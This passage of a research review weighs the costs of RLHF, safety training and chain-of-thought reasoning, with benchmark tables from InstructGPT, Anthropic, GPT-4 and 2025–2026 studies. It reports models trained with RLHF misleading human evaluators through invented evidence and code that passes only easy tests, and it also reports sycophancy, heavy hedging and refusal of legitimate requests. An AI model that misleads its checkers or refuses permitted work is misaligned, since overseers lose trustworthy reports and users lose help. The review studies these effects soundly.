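For the main test, contractors compared outputs on prompts from customers whose data had not been used in training. A model's *win rate* is the share of comparisons it wins, so a win rate of 85% doesn't mean that 85% of its answers are right or that the winning answers are much better. It also depends on the judges. Contractors who had supplied the training data agreed with each other only 73% of the time, and they had to guess what the customer who wrote each prompt had wanted. But their taste doesn't seem to have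 been unusual, because a second group who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT about as often.

Contractors may choose an answer without checking it, so a win rate is a reasonable measure of whether customers will like a model but a weaker measure of whether its answers are correct.

### InstructGPT's gains and losses

The contractors preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the raw GPT-3 with 175 billion. They preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time when both models had 175 billion parameters. On tasks such as summarizing, where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text, InstructGPT added invented information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

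On several standard language tests, however, RLHF lowered the largest model's scores. The table shows these losses and how much of them Ouyang and colleagues recovered by mixing some of the original text training back into RLHF. SQuAD and DROP test reading comprehension, and HellaSwag tests common sense by asking for the most plausible continuation of a passage. Each test has its own scale, and higher scores are better.

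| Test | Worked examples in the prompt | GPT-3 | RLHF | RLHF with original text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | None | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuAD | A few | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | None | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP | A few | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English | None | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| French to English | A few | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag | None | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| HellaSwag | A few | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

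The repair turned the loss on HellaSwag into a small gain and recovered roughly 70 to 75% of the loss in translation, but only 15% of the loss on DROP without worked examples.

Some of the remaining loss on DROP may be due to how the model phrases its answers. The test measures how closely the words of a response match a short target such as "25 to 44". A model that replies "The second largest group was 25 to 44" is right, but scores only a little over half the marks. When worked examples showed the expected form, the repaired model was only two points behind GPT-3. Without examples, the model trained only to imitate the contractors' responses also did badly, scoring 15.8. The reward model therefore can't have caused most of the loss seen without examples.

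Mixing in the original training text seems to have been necessary to restore the lost scores. In experiments with the smallest model, making the penalty for moving away from its starting point 100 times as strong didn't restore them. Mixing in the text roughly doubled the training time, but training the largest InstructGPT model still took less than 2% of the computing power OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.

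### Larger models

Bai and colleagues used similar training at Anthropic on models of up to 52 billion parameters, but got a better result. They tested general knowledge (MMLU and TriviaQA), school science (ARC and OpenBookQA), common sense (HellaSwag) and predicting the last word of a passage (Lambada). They reported that, on prompts without worked examples, the training improved the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models' scores on every test except TriviaQA. Models below about 10 billion parameters scored worse after the training, which is an alignment tax.

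Size may not be the only reason for this pattern. The crowdworkers had mostly talked to 52-billion-parameter models, so their feedback may have suited those models best. The researchers also listed the possible answers in multiple-choice questions, which tended to help large models and hurt small ones. Still, they reasonably warned that alignment research on small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions.

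OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the scores of a much stronger model, GPT-4, before and after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams. The prompts included worked examples. The average score was 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after. Scores rose on 13 exams and fell on 15, sometimes by more than ten points. For instance, AP Chemistry rose from 58.3% to 71.7%, while AP Microeconomics fell from 90.0% to 76.7%. The exams were short, so many of these changes could be due to chance, but the average gives no sign of a substantial alignment tax, positive or negative.

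### New abilities or easier access to old ones?

A raw model often fails to answer a question it could answer if it recognized what the user wanted. In one example from Ouyang and colleagues, the prompt was an instruction in French to write a short story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece. InstructGPT wrote the story, while GPT-3 replied with three more story assignments, which is a plausible continuation of a page of writing exercises.

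Researchers call it *elicitation* when training or a better prompt brings out an ability the model already had. Worked examples in the prompt are an easy way to test for this, because they show a raw model what to do without changing its weights. If RLHF had given the models new abilities, they should still outperform the raw models when the raw models get such examples.

Much of the advantage disappears when prompts include examples. InstructGPT's win rate over GPT-3 fell from 85% to 71% when GPT-3 was given a few examples in its prompt. In the reward model's formula, those win rates correspond to score differences of 1.73 and 0.90, so the examples closed about half the gap. Two of the researchers chose the prompt through a contest in which each spent an hour looking for good ones. The bonus that Bai and colleagues found on standard tests also vanished when the prompts contained examples,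 and the two versions of GPT-4 no longer differed clearly. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's ability on exams came mainly from its original training.

A programming test gave a similar result. Bai and colleagues took models trained on Python code and gave them RLHF on ordinary conversations, which contained almost no programming. The largest model got better at writing Python functions, and the researchers thought it had probably become better at following instructions in general. But the same code model without RLHF did slightly better than the RLHF version when its prompt contained a few sample conversations, including some with code.

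The remaining half of InstructGPT's lead shows that a few examples can't entirely replace the training. Nor does all training on instructions produce the same gain. Ouyang and colleagues trained two versions of GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, large public collections of language tasks with written instructions. Both did about as well as GPT-3 with a good prompt, and InstructGPT beat the FLAN version 78% of the time and the T0 version 79% of the time. Part of the reason may be that InstructGPT learned from the same kind of customer prompts used in the test, while the public collections contained more classification and short questions than customers usually asked for.

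Elicitation is still worth doing, because most customers don't want to write worked examples before every request. People prefer a model trained to help them over one that wasn't, but this is fairly weak evidence for a negative alignment tax because it doesn't show whether the safety part of the training contributed anything.

### Training for helpfulness alone

The InstructGPT results can't settle that question because the model was close to helpfulness-only. During training, the contractors prioritized helpfulness even when a request was potentially harmful, although they prioritized truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. RLHF made the model better at following instructions, including harmful ones. When a prompt asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, GPT-3 produced a list of other questions, while InstructGPT suggested hiding things in clothing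 and switching bar codes.

InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when instructed to be respectful, but this advantage disappeared without the instruction. When instructed to produce toxic output, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3.

Bai and colleagues came closer to a fair comparison by training some models only on judgments of helpfulness and others on judgments of both helpfulness and harmlessness. Crowdworkers who judged only helpfulness preferred the helpfulness-only models. Training for harmlessness therefore had a positive alignment tax relative to training for helpfulness alone, as the commenter on the 2024 LessWrong post had expected. The helpfulness-only models were also much easier to provoke into harmful behavior.

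The data collection method may have inflated this tax. To find weaknesses, crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful responses and then chose the *more* harmful of two. The model therefore learned what to avoid, but saw few examples of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request. Some early versions learned to recommend therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers partly fixed this by using more helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning.

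The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness also seemed to shrink as models grew. When the researchers gave harmlessness ten times as much weight in training reward models, accuracy at predicting which response was more helpful fell by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% for one with 52 billion. These figures are for reward models, which score answers, so they don't directly measure the effect on an assistant.

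One comparison instead favored the helpful and harmless model. Crowdworkers preferred its responses to those of professional writers 56% of the time, compared with 51% for the helpfulness-only model. The writers' prompts were easy and not very realistic, so this result doesn't overturn the main one, but it suggests that harmlessness training does little to worsen responses to ordinary requests. The standard tests can't confirm this, because the improvements reported on them were for models trained on both goals.

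Anthropic's later method, described in *Constitutional AI* (2022), starts with an assistant trained only to be helpful and then, in a separate stage, trains it to be harmless as well. A competitor could therefore stop after the first stage.

### What safety training costs reasoning models

All of these results are for models from 2023 or earlier. More recent studies often measure a *safety tax*, the drop in reasoning performance when a developer adds safety training to a model that already reasons well. Such a model is a harder baseline than a raw model because it can already follow instructions.

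In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models to imitate refusals of 1,000 harmful questions, with five passes through the examples. The training used no preferences or reward model, so it was not RLHF. One set of examples had the same short reasoning before every refusal. The other, a sample from the SafeChain collection, contained long reasoning. They measured accuracy on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, and the share of 1,000 new harmful questions that got a harmful answer.

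| Model | Training | GPQA accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1 | None added | 58.6% | 60.4% |
| s1.1 | Short refusals | 35.4% | 0.8% |
| s1.1 | Long reasoning | 51.5% | 30.8% |
| DeepSeek | None added | 55.6% | 50.7% |
| DeepSeek | Short refusals | 40.4% | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek | Long reasoning | 54.6% | 42.1% |
| LIMO | None added | 49.5% | 29.5% |
| LIMO | Short refusals | 34.9% | 1.2% |
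| LIMO | Long reasoning | 41.4% | 30.5% |

The short refusals made all three models much safer but much worse at science. s1.1's average score on three reasoning tests fell from 63.4% to 32.5%, below the 40.8% its parent model scored before any reasoning training. Long reasoning lowered scores less but also prevented fewer harmful answers.

The results don't quite support Huang and colleagues' conclusion that there seems to be an unavoidable trade-off when safety training follows reasoning training. LIMO lost eight points of accuracy after training on the long examples, yet gave slightly more harmful answers. DeepSeek lost only one point and became somewhat safer. Its long examples had originally come from a related DeepSeek model, and the researchers suspected that safety data does less damage when it resembles what a model would write itself.

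The training was also unusually narrow. A model trained for five rounds to produce the same short thought before refusing may learn to stop reasoning early. The researchers did not run the same kind of training on harmless questions with short reasoning, which would have shown how much of the loss came from safety. InstructGPT had a similar problem with narrow training, and mixing in other text recovered much of the lost performance. Developers can also train for safety and reasoning together, as DeepSeek did in the last stage of R1's training.

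SafeChain's creators had earlier reported that training on it improved reasoning on some tests, but Huang and colleagues could not reproduce this. Other researchers have since looked for ways to lower the tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews several, including one that, during safety training, freezes the parameters most important for reasoning. It also cites a study in which safety examples with shorter reasoning gave a better trade-off between safety and reasoning, so the fixed wording of the short refusals may have done more damage than their length.

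*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes experiments in which Lin and colleagues found that ordinary RLHF made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and question answering, similar to InstructGPT's losses. Of the remedies they tried, *model merging*, which combines the parameters of different versions of a model, worked best. According to the survey, a slight loss remains even with such remedies.

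Other proposals change the kind of training or when it happens. To improve safety without lowering reasoning performance, *SAVeR²* (2026) first teaches a reasoning model to think about safety, then selects moderately difficult examples, and then uses reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) instead adds artificial documents to a model's original training text. This improved alignment with only a marginal effect on general abilities, and the researchers hoped to remove that effect with minor changes.

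These projects mostly aim for a tax of zero, a more modest goal than a negative one. *SAVeR²* counts any improvement as zero tax, so the tax it measures can't be negative. The evidence doesn't show that a loss is inevitable either. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate safety, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that improving one must reduce the other. That seems right, given how much the loss varied among just three models with the same parent model.

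### Do people find the answers easier to check?

Even if RLHF improves performance, it supports the claim that more checkable training methods perform better only if people can check the model's answers more reliably afterwards. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* and found that people checked answers less reliably after RLHF.

The study used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, a model wrote a program to solve a difficult problem, and the program counted as correct only if it passed every test in a large set. Both models had about 7 billion parameters and had already learned to imitate good solutions, so the baseline in each comparison was a model that could already follow instructions.

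The evaluators were 35 experienced readers for the first task and ten university students with programming experience for the second. They judged outputs on 250 questions per task without knowing whether the model had produced them before or after RLHF. They had three minutes per question or ten minutes per program, and could run the programs on their own test cases. They were paid more for correct judgments.

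For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, and the other on people's judgments of answers to this kind of question. In the table, "errors" are the evaluators' wrong judgments of any kind. The last column shows how much more often they accepted a wrong answer after RLHF, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after.

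| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Errors before RLHF | Errors after RLHF | Rise in wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% | 23.5 points |
| Reading, task judgments | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% | 24.1 points |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% | 18.3 points |

After RLHF, the models' answers were hardly more correct, but people approved of them more often. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

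The evaluators' comments help explain this. After RLHF, the models defended wrong answers with selected or invented evidence and with arguments that contained subtle errors. They more often wrote programs that passed the evaluators' simple tests but failed harder ones. Their programs also became less readable and contained fewer of the common mistakes that people look for. An earlier study had detected deliberately planted bad behavior almost perfectly by examining a model's internal activity, but the same technique did no better than chance here.

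Nobody can read 5,000 tokens carefully in three minutes, so the evaluators would probably have caught more errors with an hour. But the people whose judgments trained the task-specific reward model had no time limit, and that reward model led to the highest error rate, so rushed training labels can't be the whole explanation.

The programming result is less surprising. The researchers had too few human judgments to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests. Evaluators in a pilot study had relied on about two simple tests per program, and the reward matched their judgments almost as well as those judgments matched each other. The reward is a reasonable stand-in for a hurried reviewer, but a program that passes only two easy tests will often be wrong. A company with better tests or more careful reviewers might avoid much of this effect.

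Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had seen the same weakness two years earlier. When asked for the origin of the word "gaol", their model gave a fluent answer with subtle mistakes that most readers would not notice without a reference book. They warned that human raters stop penalizing errors this subtle, and gave this as one reason not to rely on human feedback to make models honest.

### Confidence and flattery

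A person who can't check everything might decide what to check by how confident the model is. This works if the model is *calibrated*, meaning that answers it gives an 80% probability are right about 80% of the time. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was highly calibrated on multiple-choice questions from MMLU before RLHF, and significantly less so afterwards. Its average exam score barely changed, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the drop in calibration.

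Poor calibration has persisted in models since GPT-4, according to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), which argues that standard training damages calibration because developers don't measure it. Most tests give zero marks both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know", so a blind guess among four options earns a quarter of a mark more on average than admitting ignorance. Scoring, rather than human preferences, therefore causes part of the problem. The conversational format also contributes, since models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from the user.

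RLHF can also increase *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. A rater who believes something false may prefer an answer that repeats the mistake, and the reward model will learn from that preference. This undermines checking, because someone who asks a model for a second opinion may get their own opinion back and take it as confirmation.

Rewarding a model for people's approval can also make it too cautious. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to reward humility, and suspected that this was partly why InstructGPT hedged so much. When asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict this, and listed what the answer might depend on. Such an answer gives so little information that a reader can't easily find an error in it.

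### Why developers adopted it anyway

The case for RLHF is that it made language models useful to far more people. Leike wrote in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that most customers would probably still choose InstructGPT even if OpenAI used much more computing power to generate a raw model's answers. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, more alignment training was a better investment than a larger model, so even a company with no interest in safety would have a reason to do it.

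Later models also became less harmful. By OpenAI's measurements, GPT-4 responded to requests for forbidden content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. It produced toxic text in 0.73% of cases on a standard test, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. This reduction came in a product that people wanted to use, but RLHF doesn't account for all of the reduction, since the two models differed in other ways and OpenAI also used GPT-4 itself to grade responses against written rules.

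RLHF may have made some answers easier to check in a basic sense. GPT-3 sometimes responded to a request with more requests, which left nothing to check, whereas InstructGPT gave an answer. InstructGPT also invented facts about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks where the source text was available for comparison. Wen and colleagues found a problem that arises later, when a model can already give relevant answers and further training rewards it for making them convincing.

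Preference studies can also understate the alignment tax. Leike noted that the comparison between InstructGPT and raw models left out content restrictions, which could add to the tax by making a model refuse legitimate requests. For example, an early version of GPT-4 refused to help someone find cheap cigarettes. OpenAI then rewarded the model for answering acceptable requests as well as for refusing forbidden ones, and a later version warned about smoking, then suggested local tobacco shops and duty-free stores.

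## Benchmark comparisons of step-by-step reasoning with direct answers

Chain of thought is easier to test than RLHF or step grading, because a researcher can put the same question to the same model twice, asking once for reasoning and once for only the answer. More than a thousand such comparisons have been published, and those on mathematics mostly favor reasoning. But the model writes many more tokens when it reasons, so part of the advantage may come from the extra computation.

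### The first results

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) compared two kinds of prompt without retraining the models. Both kinds put worked examples, usually eight, before each question, but only one included a few sentences of reasoning before the answer in each example. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, Google's PaLM with 540 billion parameters scored 17.9% with direct answers and 56.9% with reasoning. OpenAI's InstructGPT rose from 15.6% to 46.9%.

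Smaller models gained little from step-by-step reasoning, and many got worse. On GSM8K, a version of InstructGPT with 6.7 billion parameters fell from 4.0% to 2.4%, and Google's LaMDA with 8 billion fell from 3.2% to 1.6%. These models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and often did not reach a final answer. Clear gains appeared only at around 100 billion parameters. Easy problems also left little room for improvement. On single-operation problems, the largest PaLM model scored 94.1% with or without step-by-step reasoning.

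In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) got much of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning without any worked examples. They began the model's answer with "Let's think step by step", then used a second prompt to get the final answer. InstructGPT's accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. Giving the model eight example questions with answers but no reasoning raised its MultiArith accuracy only to 33.8%, so showing it the expected format can't explain most of the gain. The wording of the prompt also mattered. On MultiArith, "Let's think" scored 57.5% and "Don't think. Just feel." scored 18.8%.

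The phrase didn't help on common-sense questions. In one example, the model had to say where a well-used toy car is likely to be. When it answered directly, it chose "child's room", which matched the answer key. When it reasoned step by step, it concluded that the car would be in a child's room and the room would be in a house, so it chose "house". That answer was marked wrong, although a reader can follow every step of the reasoning.

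The choice of baseline could also reverse the result. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, reasoning raised accuracy from 12.7% to 54.8% with one way of asking for the final answer and lowered it from 54.3% to 52.3% with another. Guessing would get about half of these questions right, so the 12.7% probably reflects answers that the scoring program couldn't read.

Wei and colleagues also checked whether the reasoning was sound. They read 50 solutions in which the largest LaMDA model had answered a GSM8K problem correctly, and found only one or two that had reached the right answer by luck.

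### The gain at equal cost

None of these comparisons gave the two methods equal computing power. Leike converts performance into computing power, which allows a fairer comparison. A rough version is possible here because Wei and colleagues tested PaLM at several sizes.

A model's computation per token grows roughly in proportion to its number of parameters, so PaLM with 540 billion parameters uses about 8.7 times as much computation per token as PaLM with 62 billion. In the worked example where Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys two cans of three, the question contains 27 items (words, numbers and symbols), the direct answer 4 and the reasoned answer 25. If all eight examples and the test question were this long, the smaller model with reasoning would process 468 items and the larger one without it 279. The smaller model would then use about a fifth of the computation (62 × 468 against 540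 × 279). It also scored higher on GSM8K, with 29.9% against 17.9%. The tax for reasoning on these problems is therefore roughly −80% or lower.

The same comparison is less favorable on other tests:

| Test | 62 billion, direct | 62 billion, reasoning | 540 billion, direct | 540 billion, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (word problems) | 9.6% | 29.9% | 17.9% | 56.9% |
| MAWPS (easier word problems) | 61.8% | 80.3% | 79.2% | 93.3% |
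| SVAMP (varied word problems) | 48.2% | 46.7% | 69.4% | 79.0% |
| AQuA (multiple-choice algebra) | 25.6% | 22.4% | 25.2% | 35.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 65.4% | 68.1% | 78.1% | 79.9% |
| StrategyQA | 58.4% | 63.4% | 68.6% | 77.8% |
| Plausibility of sports sentences | 72.1% | 93.6% | 80.5% | 95.4% |

The smaller model with reasoning beat the larger one without it on GSM8K and the sports sentences, was about level on MAWPS, and lost on the other four. Those losses suggest that a developer answering common-sense questions in 2022 might have done better to use a larger model than to add reasoning to a smaller one. The comparison isn't conclusive, though, because the smaller model had probably used much less computation. The difference could have been used for majority voting, which Kojima and colleagues list as raising the largest PaLM's GSM8K score from 56.9% to 74.4%.

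### Which tasks benefit

In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) examined which types of task show these gains. They screened all 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences, one on machine learning and two on language processing, and kept the 110 that compared chain of thought with direct answers. These papers contained 1,218 comparisons, which they sorted by type of task.

Chain of thought raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or tracking objects, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On other tasks, average accuracy was 56.8% with chain of thought and 56.1% without it. Sprague and colleagues did not count that difference as a success for chain of thought, because a fair test would let the direct method use as much computation, for example by combining its answers to several prompts.

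Published results may favor tasks on which the method works, but the researchers' own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern. Step-by-step reasoning raised scores by as much as 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH. It made little or no difference on tests of common sense, language understanding or reading comprehension. On 13 datasets that tested common sense, knowledge and informal reasoning, only 59 of 182 comparisons showed a statistically significant gain. Of those 59, 26 were on MMLU and its harder version, MMLU Pro, which include mathematics.

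The result was clearest on MMLU, where as much as 95% of the total gain from step-by-step reasoning came from questions that had an equals sign in their text or in the model's response. On the other questions, direct answers were almost exactly as accurate.

To find out why, Sprague and colleagues separated planning from calculation. They had models turn each problem into a formal plan, such as a short Python program. The model then either answered at once, worked through the plan in words, or passed it to an external program that executed it exactly. For many models and datasets, most of the gain came from working through the steps rather than from having a plan, and the external program usually did this better than the model.

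In that result, the format that performed better was also easier to verify, because a person can inspect a short program and anyone can run it again. But the gain came from exact calculation and would have been the same if nobody had looked at the program. The result applies only to problems that a model can translate into code or formal logic. As an example of a question that doesn't translate, Sprague and colleagues ask where on a river you could catch water in an upright cup on a sunny day.

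Their tests mostly cover short answers. In the one set of long, open-ended responses, asking the model to write a plan first improved scores only slightly. They also used prompts to elicit the reasoning, and suggested that models trained more heavily to reason might benefit on a wider range of tasks.

### Tasks where reasoning lowers accuracy

Psychologists know of several tasks that people do worse on when they put their thoughts into words. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested language models on six of these tasks, and reasoning greatly reduced performance on three.

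In the first, the model saw 15 strings of letters generated by a hidden set of rules and had to judge whether a new string followed the same rules. GPT-4o was right 87.5% of the time when it answered directly and 64.4% when it reasoned first. Guessing would score 50%. OpenAI's o1-preview, which always reasons, scored 57.7% on a subset of the problems, where GPT-4o scored 94.0% answering directly. These are different models, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap of 36 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did no worse when it reasoned first.

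The second task was to pick out one face from five that all fitted the same verbal description. All six models did worse with reasoning, though one of the drops was small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 64.0% to 51.2%. A description such as "young woman with short brown hair" fits all five faces, so writing it down can't help a model choose between them.

In the third task, the model had to learn which of two groups each of ten vehicles belonged to, with feedback after every guess. One feature predicted the group 80% of the time, while the license plate identified each vehicle exactly. GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 passes through the list to classify every vehicle correctly when it answered directly. With reasoning it needed 12.5, and it often failed to finish within the limit of 15. It got stuck at eight out of ten because it kept returning to the rule that was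 right 80% of the time. When the researchers firmly told the model to match license plates, reasoning no longer put it at a disadvantage. The problem was therefore the approach the model tended to choose when it reasoned, which better training might fix.

Results on the other three tasks were mixed. On one set of sentences, reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy at spotting logical contradictions from about 53% to 94%, but lowered the scores of Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Reasoning made no clear difference to performance on a puzzle about tilting glasses of water. It mostly helped with choosing the best of four apartments from a long list of features. People do badly at this task when they deliberate, probably because they can't remember all the features, whereas a model has the whole list in its prompt.

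Liu and colleagues chose these tasks because thinking harms people's performance on them, so the results don't show how common such losses are in ordinary use. They do show that the alignment tax can be large and positive when the useful pattern is hard to put into words. A developer who required written reasons for every judgment would lose accuracy on such tasks, and the reasons would be a poor guide to the right answer.

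### Models trained to think first

By 2025, many models wrote out steps without being asked. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (2025), Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School tested how much a prompt to reason step by step still helped. For ordinary models, the prompt generally raised average accuracy a little but also caused some errors on questions the models would otherwise have got right. For models trained to reason, it added little or no accuracy and made responses take considerably longer. The prompt is therefore mostly redundant, though reasoning itself may still help.

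A better test for current models is to switch their reasoning on and off. Many now have a *thinking mode*, in which they write a long chain of thought before the answer, and a non-thinking mode that skips it. *HRBench* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two modes in six models on mathematics, science and programming. The table shows the change in average accuracy on five tests and the average number of tokens the model wrote per question.

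| Model | Parameters | Change with thinking | Tokens without thinking | Tokens with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 2 billion | −6.9 points | 14,000 | 26,600 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | −1.5 points | 5,500 | 16,400 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 20 billion | +11.9 points | 800 | 19,700 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 36 billion | +24.5 points | 915 | 13,500 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | +3.7 points | 1,700 | 3,200 |
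| Kimi-K2.5 | 1.1 trillion | +1.6 points | 2,400 | 8,900 |

The number of tokens the models wrote in non-thinking mode explains much of this pattern. The two models that gained most from thinking wrote fewer than 1,000 tokens without it. The other four wrote thousands, so they were clearly working through the problems in their answers. On the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, Qwen3.5-9B wrote an average of 12,800 tokens per problem in non-thinking mode. Such a model reasons in both modes, so a small difference between them shows only that a second, longer round of reasoning adds little.

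Turning reasoning "off" also means different things at different companies. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared five model families with reasoning on and off, using the same model weights and changing only the provider's setting. OpenAI's "none" setting disables the reasoning system, while the lowest setting of Google's Gemini 3 Flash still allows a little reasoning.

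The effect varied by subject even within one model. Thinking raised Qwen3.5-9B's score on the AIME from 53.3% to 70.0%, which is five more problems. It made almost no difference on the easier MATH problems (85.0% with thinking and 86.8% without), although it used more than five times as many tokens. It lowered the scores on two programming tests, from 35.9% to 21.6% on one and from 32.8% to 23.5% on the other. One possible reason is that some chains of thought reached a length limit before the model had finished its program, in which case the drop was due more to the limit than to reasoning.

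Recent evidence from outside mathematics and code is more mixed. *UniDial-EvalKit* (2026) reports that thinking raised scores on most conversation tests for two models of around 30 billion parameters, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen-3.6-27B. In *BrainBench* (2026), a set of common-sense puzzles, thinking helped on questions about what a speaker really means but could hurt on trick wordings and simple physics, where a model sometimes started with the right answer and then reasoned its way to a wrong one. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested operations on individual letters, such as recognizing palindromes. With one worked example in the prompt, Qwen-3.6-27B did better without thinking, and Gemma-4-31B scored the same either way on four nearly solved tasks.

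*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that models failed more often on questions about what other people believe when they reasoned for longer. Hard questions tend to produce both long chains and wrong answers, so this correlation alone is weak evidence that length causes failures. But limiting the number of thinking tokens reduced the failures, which suggests that length caused some of them. The models also tended to start from one of the offered answers and look for reasons to support it. They did better when they had to reason before matching their conclusion to an option.

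In *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, Wasif, Sandhu and Hu (2026) give a narrow example of how much the effect can differ between products. They showed four consumer chatbots eye-test charts of the letter E turned in different directions and asked which way each E pointed.

| Model | Fast mode | Thinking mode | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 64.1% | 96.6% | +32.5 points |
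| Gemini | 43.0% | 64.4% | +21.4 points |
| Claude | 76.3% | 78.9% | +2.6 points |
| GPT | 97.0% | 93.3% | −3.7 points |

GPT had almost no room to improve. The small changes for GPT and Claude are less certain than they would be if the 50,420 judgments were independent. On four of the six charts, every E pointed the same way and the models usually gave one direction for the whole chart, so its 61 letters were closer to one observation than to 61. For example, Claude in fast mode got every letter wrong on the chart where all of them pointed up. The gains for Grok and Gemini are too large for these repeated answers to explain, but the modes of different products may use very different amounts of computation.

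### What the extra tokens buy

The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that accuracy often rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer. It also notes that on trivial problems, reasoning models can write tens or even hundreds of times as much as ordinary models for a marginal gain.

How much thinking adds to the price also depends on the length of the prompt. In *UniDial-EvalKit*'s conversations, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen-3.6-27B each produced about 350 tokens of output without it, and thinking multiplied this by 3.7 for Gemma and 5.5 for Qwen. But the input was about 9,000 tokens, and companies usually charge less for input. If an input token cost a sixth as much as an output token, thinking would raise the total price by about 50% for Gemma and 90% for Qwen. For a short question with a long chain of thought, the price would rise nearly in proportion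 to the output.

Nolasque, Grey and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Costs Tokens*, compared two systems using GPT-5.4 mini on 1,000 questions that required calculations from financial reports. One system retrieved evidence and answered in a single call. The other planned its search for evidence, drafted an answer, and had a program check the draft's sources, units and arithmetic. Both had the same token limit, set in advance, with each input token counted as a sixth of an output token.

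With a limit of 1,000 tokens, the single call got 18% right and the planning system 0.1%, because planning left no room for an answer. At 1,500 tokens the planning system led 24% to 20.6%, and it stayed three to five points ahead up to 42,000 tokens, where the scores were about 44% and 40%. At 1,500 tokens it could write only one draft, so its early lead must have come mostly from planning and not from replacing drafts that failed the check. The comparison was less even at larger budgets, because the single call could use the extra tokens to read more evidence but not to write a longer answer or vote among several. Voting might have closed a gap of four points.

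Developers can also avoid using reasoning on every question. Ning and colleagues wrote prompts that let each model decide how much to think. Compared with always thinking, this raised Qwen3.5-9B's average accuracy by 6.7 points and cut its tokens by 24%. Kimi-K2.5 gained 6.9 points with 17% fewer tokens. Seed-OSS-36B lost 5.2 points and gpt-oss-20B lost 3.5, though gpt-oss-20B used only a fifth as many tokens. These losses contradict Ning and colleagues' description of the prompts as raising accuracy and cutting tokens throughout their tests.

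Even a company that ignored safety would therefore want its models to reason before answering in mathematics, formal logic and other work with many exact steps. In common sense, perception and conversation, it would have to test whether reasoning first helps each model on each task. In Ning and colleagues' tests, models that already wrote long answers used two to four times as many tokens with the extra reasoning, and the two models whose answers were otherwise brief used 15 to 25 times as many.

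## Experiments that alter the reasoning text

Step-by-step reasoning gives a model both readable words and extra computation, and checkability can help explain the higher accuracy only if the words themselves contribute to it. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) notes that prompting a model for a chain of thought changes both at once, so it is hard to tell from ordinary comparisons which one improved accuracy.

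Researchers have tried to separate the two by replacing the reasoning with dots, by training models on reasoning from other problems, and by letting models reason in numbers that they never turn into words.

### Dots instead of reasoning

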